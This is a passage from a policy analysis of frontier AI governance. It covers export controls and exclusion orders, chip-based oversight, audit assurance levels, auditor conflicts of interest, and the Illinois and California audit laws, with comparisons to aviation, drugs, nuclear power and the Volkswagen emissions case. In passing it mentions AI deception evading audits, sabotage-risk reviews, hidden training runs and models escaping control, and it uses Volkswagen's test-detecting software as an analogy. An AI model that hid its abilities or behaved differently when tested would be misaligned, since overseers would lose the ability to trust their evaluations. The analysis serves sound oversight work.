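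Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that, in exchange for the lifting of export controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic describes its promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The promises include giving officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assigning staff to help with the tests, and setting aside computing power for government research.

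The new classifier may not have improved safety much. If the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, as Anthropic says, the company made its product slightly worse to block something harmless. The earlier access may help more, because officials who have already tested a model's safeguards can more quickly judge the next report about them.

Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, Trump's order on voluntary reviews had ruled out using its provisions to create a licensing requirement. The export order affected Fable 5 much as a licensing requirement would have, except that it came after the launch.

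### Why exclusion works within hours

The European Commission can take years to fine a developer because it first has to gather evidence and hear the company's reply, whereas the Commerce Department only had to send a letter. Anthropic then had to persuade officials to change their minds while losing business every day. In the earlier example of a model that earns $100 million a month, an 18-day shutdown would cost about $60 million, twice the expected fine for a weak safeguard.

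A government ban also discourages other customers, without officials having to supervise them. Several agencies stopped using Claude on the same Friday as Trump's post. Law firms advised contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the ban. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, but contractors deciding what to do that weekend couldn't count on a court to rule that way.

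The ban on contractors also made the threat much larger. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that full exclusion from federal and defence work could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. The company made that estimate for a lawsuit, but even a tenth of it would exceed the agreement's annual value.

A government can quickly cut off a developer's customers and still not get what it wants. Anthropic met the June demands in less than three weeks, but nine months after Trump's February order it was still fighting the Pentagon in court. A new classifier was a relatively small concession, whereas Anthropic had called the two military restrictions essential to its founding purpose. Lin's injunction also removed much of the pressure after 27 days, so we can't tell whether Anthropic would have held out against a complete ban.

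Anthropic had other reasons to settle quickly in June. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) pointed out that open hostility from the administration could hinder the sale, as could the risk of the government switching its models off again.

### No published standard and no hearing

Before 12 June, a developer had no way to find out how serious a bypass would have to be for the government to withdraw a model. The standard can't be that no bypass exists, because Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model fully resistant. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a bypass on four things:

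- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

A scale like this would let officials treat a minor flaw differently from one that opens up all of a model's hacking abilities. But the companies would help write the standard the government judges them by, and they have an interest in setting a high threshold for withdrawal.

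In the Pentagon case, Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, which Anthropic had no technical means to do. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic 2026), the company didn't receive the determination until 19 March, ten days after it had sued. Giving it a few days to reply in writing would probably have corrected the mistake. The Pentagon might still have excluded the company because of the risk from future updates, so a hearing would have improved the reasons for the decision without necessarily changing the result.

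The D.C. Circuit excused the lack of process partly because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Some dangers are too urgent for officials to exchange letters with a developer before acting. In an emergency, the European Commission may order interim measures if the evidence suggests a breach. An American law could also let officials act first, but require them to give written reasons within a few days. The order would expire unless they renewed it.

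A company has even less protection against an export order than against a procurement ban. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the administrative law that Anthropic used against the Pentagon, but a company can still bring constitutional claims.

### Similar models, different treatment

If Anthropic's tests were accurate, an attacker who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have used GPT-5.5 for the same tasks. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American export order couldn't have withdrawn, also passed Anthropic's comparison. Cutting off one of several equally useful models does little to stop attackers. It can also hurt defenders. The organisations that used Mythos 5 to protect software lost access to it for two weeks.

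Officials also restricted the first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month. Treating a more capable model more strictly may be reasonable, even if both models performed equally well on the tasks in one report. But the government published no comparison of the two models, so OpenAI and other developers can't tell whether it treated Anthropic more strictly because its model was more dangerous or because the company was less popular in Washington.

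The Pentagon dispute gives them some grounds for suspicion. Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic either as a risk to national security or as essential to it, depending on which would get him the contract he wanted. Lin saw this as evidence that the security rationale was not genuine. The D.C. Circuit found no link between the designation and Anthropic's public statements. Even by the court's account, though, the company became a security risk by insisting on limits that the Pentagon had long accepted.

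Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the June order but said it showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to a blog post by the email company Paubox. Anthropic doesn't object to the government having the power to block unsafe models. It wants the law to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

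### What other developers could learn

A developer that watched both episodes might test its safeguards more thoroughly and show them to officials before launch. It might also build a way to check users' nationality, so it could obey a similar order without shutting out everyone. Greenberg Traurig advises that businesses using frontier models find out which of their staff and systems such an order might cover.

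Other lessons developers could draw would make AI less safe. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit in October that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* lists officials from Republican and Democratic administrations among them. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included some safeguards, but developers can see that the government can buy from other companies.

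Companies may also become less willing to report flaws. Amazon's researchers were right to report what they found, but their report led to the model being withdrawn worldwide. A company that finds a weakness in its own product might now describe it more vaguely, or keep it quiet until it has a fix, to avoid losing the product. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and Anthropic responded to the episode by inviting outside researchers to send it more bypasses.

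### Access to chips in return for oversight

A government could instead announce its conditions in advance and apply them to every developer. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes giving companies access to the most advanced AI chips only if they accept oversight. A company that refused would not be allowed to build up the huge concentration of chips needed to train a frontier model.

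Under this plan, a developer would first tell the government about any planned training run above a threshold, such as 10^26 operations. Later it might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and perhaps wait for approval. It would also have to protect the model against theft. Owners of large data centres would report how their chips were being used, and auditors would check for secret training runs. Independent testers would examine the model, and regulators could demand more tests or better safeguards before its release.

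In one proposed check, an auditor would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip didn't return a solution in time, it might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use without seeing what it was computing.

Belfield would extend the idea to whole countries. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. He compares this to the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and argues that chips are in one respect easier to control, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the controlled nuclear goods each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A frontier data centre is also hard to hide, because by 2030 it could use as much electricity as a city of a million people.

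This approach has considerable advantages over the June order. Developers would know the conditions before they spent billions of dollars on a model, and their rivals would face the same ones. The rules would apply during training, so they could cover unreleased models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The sanction would take effect more slowly, because a company that broke the rules would still have the chips it had already bought. That would leave time for a hearing, but officials couldn't use the sanction to stop a dangerous model overnight.

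Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. Better training methods would let some dangerous models fall below the threshold. The government could lower it, but would then have to supervise many more companies, most of them harmless. Developers might also learn to spread training across many small data centres. A country that could make its own advanced chips would have little reason to join.

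Regulators can't tell from counting chips whether a model is safe, either. Somebody still has to judge the safety case, and a company could write a persuasive one based on weak tests. The auditors would mainly make sure the government knew which models to ask about.

The plan would also give officials more power over developers than they had in 2026. A government that wanted looser terms for military use could withhold chips from a company until the company agreed. A law could reduce this danger by requiring published conditions, written reasons and a right of appeal. However, the laws behind Anthropic's designations already required officials to follow procedures before designating a company. The Pentagon skipped some of them under both laws, and the D.C. Circuit treated the omission as harmless.

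Control over chips also would not have settled the argument about Fable 5. Amazon's researchers found the bypass after Anthropic had trained and released the model, when the company no longer needed permission to do so. A government would still need a way to act quickly on a flaw in a model already on sale.

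## Can outside auditors verify what developers say?

A regulator without the staff to judge a developer's safety report could have someone else judge it. The AI Office can appoint outside experts when it evaluates a model, the companies that signed the White House Accord promised to hire independent auditors, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. In the weekend test described earlier, an auditor could examine the details that an official can't see. But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the work.

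### What an audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal with more than 40 contributors, describes what a thorough audit would involve. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models and would gain customers if audits became common, though the proposal also lists at length what an audit can miss.

An auditor studying a model's behaviour has to query several versions of it, with the safety filters on and off and without the usage limits that ordinary customers face. She may also need the weights, or permission to train the model further, to look for abilities it doesn't show in ordinary tests. To judge security, she has to see how the company protects its research systems as well as its public product, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the product's safeguards.

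Governance is harder to assess from a computer. The auditor needs records of how the company decided to release a model, reports of past incidents, and interviews with staff, who may describe practices that differ from the written policy. To check published claims, she needs the raw test logs so she can repeat some of the tests. She also has to confirm that the model she examined is the one customers use. Records of how the company uses its chips could reveal a training run it hasn't disclosed.

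Companies have reason to fear leaks, but they already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers. An AI auditor could likewise work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. As with the Commission's evaluators, though, the company shouldn't be able to watch the auditor's tests.

An accurate audit of one model can still mislead. An auditor who had examined only GPT-5.6 Sol in early July, for example, might have written a correct report on it without learning about the unreleased model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends examining the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

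### Four levels of assurance

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Time and access | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
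| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, test logs, decision records and interviews | Careless testing and selective reporting | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
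| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

In the weekend example, an AAL-1 auditor could run her own test with the model's refusals turned off and might discover that it helps with biological weapons. But she would rely largely on the company's account of its own testing. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests and read the logs, so she would have a good chance of noticing how little work had gone into the tests.

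*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A few assessments had reached AAL-1 by the end of 2025. In one of them, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, weren't yet feasible, but the paper suggested that heavy investment by companies and others might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

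The proposal gives very uncertain estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and several million dollars a year for the highest levels. These are small sums for a frontier developer. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost about 0.5% as much as the $200 million delay in the earlier example.

Expertise in auditing frontier AI is scarcer than the money to fund it. The proposal estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI safety. The computer security auditing industry is much larger, but few of its firms know how to judge whether a model could deceive its developer.

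### Why a lenient auditor does well

Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer, and each year there is a 90% chance that the developer renews her contract as long as her reports are favourable. Ignoring interest, she can expect another $9 million from this client, and she loses all of it if she writes a critical report. If she writes a lenient report and somebody exposes it, she loses both this client and her other clients, who are worth $30 million to her. An auditor who cared only about money would then be honest only if the chance of exposure were above about 23%. These figures are invented, but they show why a ban on paying for favourable results isn't enough, since the developer can pick another auditor next year without mentioning the result.

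An auditor that charges a developer nothing can still depend on it. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The free access doesn't show that METR was lenient, and METR published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But a small non-profit might find it hard to do such work without help from the company it is investigating.

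In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. Such a limit would be difficult to meet here because there are so few frontier developers. A firm that earned all its income equally from eight of them would get 12.5% from each, which is above the lower limit. The firm could take on other clients, or the rules could allow a higher share, which would make the auditor more dependent.

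*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests several other sources of payment, including insurers, customers, industry levies and a fund run by a regulator. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, some exclude harm from AI altogether, and an insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has little reason to care about damage beyond its assets. The paper doesn't recommend one option over the others because there is little evidence about how well they work.

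### An experiment with pollution auditors

Some of the best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly selected 233 of the 473 plants in their sample for the new system and left the others to choose and pay their own auditors as before.

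Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund. Independent teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors could earn more by reporting accurately.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

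Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The experiment is unusually valuable because it measured changes in pollution as well as in the reports.

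The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A government that copied only the common fund, for example, shouldn't expect the whole effect.

### How much of this applies to AI

AI auditors face much the same conflict of interest, because a developer that can dismiss its auditor has as much power over her as a factory owner has over his, and probably more if it also controls her access to the model. Paying auditors from a common fund should be fairly easy to copy. Under its new AI law, Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the state's administrative costs, and it could collect auditors' fees in the same way.

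Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where many auditors could all take the same measurements. Only a few organisations know how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and some auditors specialise in one danger, such as deception. Developers may also object to an auditor who has just worked for a rival, and many experts own shares in a company they might have to examine. A regulator could still draw at random from a short list of suitable auditors, or choose one itself.

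The repeated measurements are the hardest part to copy. A second team in Gujarat could take a reading from the same chimney and compare it with a legal limit. A second auditor of an AI model could rerun a test and check the logs, which would catch invented results, but couldn't compare the model's danger with an agreed number.

The Gujarat auditors mostly knew how to measure pollution but had a reason to lie about it. An honest AI auditor might still miss a dangerous ability because nobody has invented a good test for it. Better incentives would encourage auditors to look harder and report what they found, but wouldn't give them the missing test.

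A truthful report must also reach someone with the power to act on it. The most polluting plants in Gujarat had reason to clean up because the regulator could punish or even close them. If only the company that commissioned an AI audit can act on it, an honest report may have less effect on safety.

### Illinois requires audits, and California registers auditors

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) otherwise resembles the laws in California and New York. From 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and have an outside auditor check their compliance every year. A company that becomes a large developer has 90 days to begin.

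Developers choose and pay their auditors, but they may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Auditors must have access to everything "reasonably necessary", including the unredacted versions of published documents. Developers may require auditors to read sensitive material on company premises and forbid them to take notes. These restrictions can protect secrets, but they could make it much harder for auditors to document a complicated failure.

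The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends one to the state. Officials can ask to see the report, but the law allows redactions in that version too. They might still obtain the full text in an investigation.

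Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but *Frontier AI Auditing* found no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed its own framework. An audit could make a precise promise in that framework much harder to break, which gives companies another reason to write vague ones.

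A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An AAL-2 audit could cost as much as the first penalty or more. The state can also seek penalties if an audit shows that the company broke its framework, but the law doesn't let anyone stop a release because of a bad audit.

California did almost the opposite in September, when Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire any. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and reaches conclusions independently. It must also decide how to suspend organisations that mislead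 it or do poor work.

Under SB 813, an approved organisation may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates and regardless of the result. It must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and changes to its funding, but it doesn't have to publish its findings about any company.

The companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws to register. From 2029, unregistered auditors may not sell such audits in the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The Californian news site CalMatters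 adds that the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors.

An earlier version of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. The final definition of an audit covers only the internal controls, processes and systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor checking compliance with SB 53, for example, would again start from the developer's own framework. The approved organisations must also show that they can assess risks, so they may do broader work, but no company has to request it.

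| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | No law decides; the developer has to agree |
| Who pays | The developer | Usually the developer | No law decides |
| What standard applies | The law's requirements, the developer's framework and general auditing standards | State AI law, with criteria for approving organisations still to come | None set by law |
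| Who sees the result | The public and officials, with redactions | SB 813 doesn't require publication | Whoever the developer agrees to tell |
| Who can stop a release | The developer | The developer | The developer |

The two states' laws would work better together. A developer could comply with Illinois's law by hiring an auditor that California has approved, and Illinois could require auditors to have that approval. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step towards future audit requirements, and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

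Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state couldn't expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But under both states' laws, the developer still chooses its auditor.

### Evaluators who stay inside the company

Models change within weeks, so a yearly audit can soon be out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes checking what changes slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident when it happens, and using software to monitor changes in between. An audit's conclusion would no longer be valid if the company changed the system it was based on.

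Third-party evaluators working inside a company could verify some of what it says. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic committed to the idea, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, Newsom signed an executive order bringing forward some deadlines in California's auditing laws by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing approved verification organisations inside frontier companies, Mondaq reports.

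An embedded evaluator could learn about a model while the company is still training it. An evaluator with access to the monitoring logs might have noticed the warning signs that Bonta accuses OpenAI of overlooking before the Hugging Face attack. An auditor who visits once a year would probably have come too early or too late to see them.

An outside auditor who works beside a company's staff for months may come to trust them too much. Rotating auditors would reduce this problem, but they would be less familiar with the company's systems. An auditor also depends on the company for access, and a company that embeds her voluntarily can end the arrangement when she becomes inconvenient. She would need a contract or law that protected her access and let her go to a regulator without the company's permission. The regulator would also have to be able to act on her warning.

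### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to make sure they do. Every company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would supervise them instead of every developer.

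Under this system, a government wouldn't need to know the best way to test a model. It could let one regulator examine the model's internals and another monitor its use, and see which method worked better. Private firms could also offer salaries that attract people who would otherwise work for developers.

The original version of SB 813 came close to this idea. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private organisations for renewable three-year terms. Each would have submitted its own plan for reducing dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping control. They could have certified models and withdrawn certification from those that no longer met their requirements. The final law dropped the certification system.

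Developers may choose the most lenient private regulator, and strict regulators would then lose customers until they relaxed their standards too. Auditors have the same conflict of interest, but more is at stake here because private regulators also write the detailed rules. Aviation authorities face a related problem when they let manufacturers' own staff do part of the certification.

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government check whether each regulator achieved the required outcomes and take away its licence if it didn't. A regulator that was too lenient could then no longer sell its services. This could work well for self-driving cars, where the government can count crashes per million kilometres.

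Judging regulators by their track records would work much less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose the companies under a lax regulator have a 5% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, compared with 1% under a strict one. After ten years, the lax regulator would still have about a 60% chance of a clean record. The government could count near misses instead, but a lax regulator might find fewer of them because it doesn't look as hard.

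The state could assign developers to regulators at random, as researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. Regulators could then no longer attract customers by being lenient, but they also couldn't compete on quality or price, which was the point of having a market. The government could restore some competition by giving more work to regulators that did well in its own spot checks, but it would then need some of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the private sector.

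### Less liability for audited companies

A government that doesn't want to require audits could reward developers that accept them. The original SB 813 would have given these developers an advantage in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. If an approved organisation had certified the model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the person suing would have had to prove otherwise. People who sue for negligence usually have to prove carelessness anyway, so the value of the presumption would have depended on how much evidence courts required to overcome it.

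Critics of such protection worry that a developer will take less care if it expects to pay less for the harm it causes. In the earlier example, the developer's own expected loss from a catastrophe was $50 million a year, so it would spend $40 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk. If a certificate halved the chance that it would have to pay, its expected loss would fall to $25 million a year, and it would no longer buy the safeguard.

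Supporters can reply that liability is already too weak for the largest dangers. Even without the certificate, the same developer wouldn't have bought a safeguard that cost $60 million a year. An auditor who required that safeguard before certifying the model would make the public safer despite the reduced liability. But if she required only a well-written report, the public would lose the protection of liability and get little in return.

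A legislature could limit the damage by protecting a developer only against claims over risks the auditor had examined, and by cancelling the protection if the developer had misled the auditor. It could also reserve the protection for audits by auditors the state had chosen. Developers might then decide that the protection wasn't worth going through an audit.

California settled on a weaker reward. Under the final SB 813, the fact that a company underwent an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its AI. A judge or jury can consider the audit and still find that the company was careless. Edelman's research on employers gives some reason to worry that judges could still come to treat even a poor audit as a sign of care, unless the injured person's lawyers can show what the auditor looked at and what she missed. To show that, they may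 need the parts of the report that the company has redacted.

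## What does the record of other regulated industries show?

Rules for frontier AI are too new to have much of a track record, but governments have supervised aircraft, medicines, power stations and factories for decades. They have tried delegating checks, requiring permission before sale, stationing inspectors on site and using voluntary codes. Some of these arrangements ended in well-documented disasters. A disaster can show how a system failed but not how often it works, so some of the best evidence comes from studies that compared similar plants with and without a particular rule.

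### Boeing employees checked Boeing's aircraft

A new airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part, so it lets some of the manufacturers' own employees approve work on its behalf. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

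In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and let it act on a single sensor's reading. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings repeatedly set off MCAS until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

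Some Boeing staff had known about the danger for years. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed with this plan.

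In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know about the change approved Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Not all of this broke a rule. Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, for example. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in it had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The Democratic staff's account agrees on the main point. The case is about as clear an example as any industry offers of following the required process without making the product safe.

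Delegation has also worked much better than this. American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while flying more than 10 million flights a year. The FAA meant to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and to review new and critical ones itself. That division works if officials can tell which designs are new, but on the MAX they relied on Boeing to tell them. Very little in frontier AI is familiar enough to delegate safely.

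In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and banned managers from interfering with that work. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. But the FAA still needs engineers who can understand these disclosures. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported two months later that the agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources.

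In January 2024, a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out the bolts meant to hold it. The 2020 law had focused on design, but this was a production failure. The FAA responded by limiting how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month, a useful sanction that is harsher than a fine but milder than grounding the fleet. An AI regulator could similarly cap the number of people using a model while its developer repaired the safeguards.

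The White House Accord relies partly on internal teams that check a developer's controls. Boeing's experience suggests that these teams need a protected way to report to someone outside the company, and a duty to do so.

### Drug companies have to prove their case

Before a company can sell a new drug in the US, it has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually with controlled trials, that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. If the company fails to show this, the FDA can keep the drug off the market without proving that it is dangerous. The agency's reviewers can analyse the trial data themselves instead of relying on the company's summary.

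The FDA also gets involved long before a sale. A company must submit its plans before it first tests a drug on people, and it may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Trials usually start with a few dozen people and grow to hundreds or thousands, so few people take the drug while its risks are least certain. An AI developer can also release a model in stages, but a small release may not contain the harm as well. An experimental drug mostly endangers the people who take it, while one customer with a dangerous model could harm people who have never used it.

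Even a good drug trial misses rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it strikes one in 100,000, the chance is about 3%. The same arithmetic applies to AI. If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, testers who send it 10,000 requests have only a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers send 100 million requests a day, it would happen about 100 times daily.

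Drug regulators have to keep monitoring drugs after approving them. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help the FDA hire reviewers, and the agency has agreed to aim for fixed review times. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million. If eight AI developers each paid $4 million per model for four major models a year, the fees would raise $128 million, almost 13 times CAISI's budget.

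A regulator that depends on fees might become too friendly to the companies that pay them. This risk is smaller for the FDA than for an AI auditor, because a drug company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't choose a different reviewer. The FDA's review deadlines may be a greater danger. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data.

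### Inspectors on site and competitors who share the bill

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They work there every day, can watch operators without warning, and move on after several years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. This resembles the proposal to embed evaluators in AI companies, except that the inspectors work for the government and the plant's owner can't send them away.

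Having inspectors permanently on site didn't prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers discovered that acid leaking for years had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had the power to close the plant, and its staff had wanted it shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to the company had influenced this decision.

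The nuclear industry has its own inspectors in addition to the government's. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that run American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other companies to assess each plant. The companies have a financial reason to take these assessments seriously, because federal law requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The limit on this contribution is more than $150 million per reactor.

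A similar pool could help in the earlier example, where a developer worth $50 billion refused to spend $60 million a year on a safeguard because its own expected loss from a catastrophe was only $50 million a year. Suppose eight such developers shared liability, and each could lose everything if any of them caused a catastrophe. The safeguard would then save each of them $50 million a year, or $400 million in total, so the group would have good reason to demand it or even help pay for it.

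The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded that INPO greatly reduced the risk of accidents, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study mainly of the chemical industry. Rees thought it helped that there were few companies, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the NRC stood behind INPO as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one case the NRC inspected the plant and shut it down. This evidence comes from a detailed case study with no comparison group of similar plants outside INPO.

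AI developers are also few, and a scandal at one can damage the reputation of the rest. But they compete fiercely, whereas many nuclear companies sold electricity in separate regions and lost little by helping one another. An AI developer that showed its rivals how it tests models might give away commercial secrets.

### A car that recognised the test

Regulators used to measure car emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the test from clues such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

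Road tests led to the discovery of Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which the official laboratory test had missed. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University attached portable instruments to a few diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagen models polluted far more than they should have. Californian and federal officials investigated for more than a year. In September 2015, after the officials threatened not to approve its diesel models for the following year, Volkswagen admitted the fraud. The power to withhold approval worked well in this case, but only because the researchers had measured the cars outside the laboratory.

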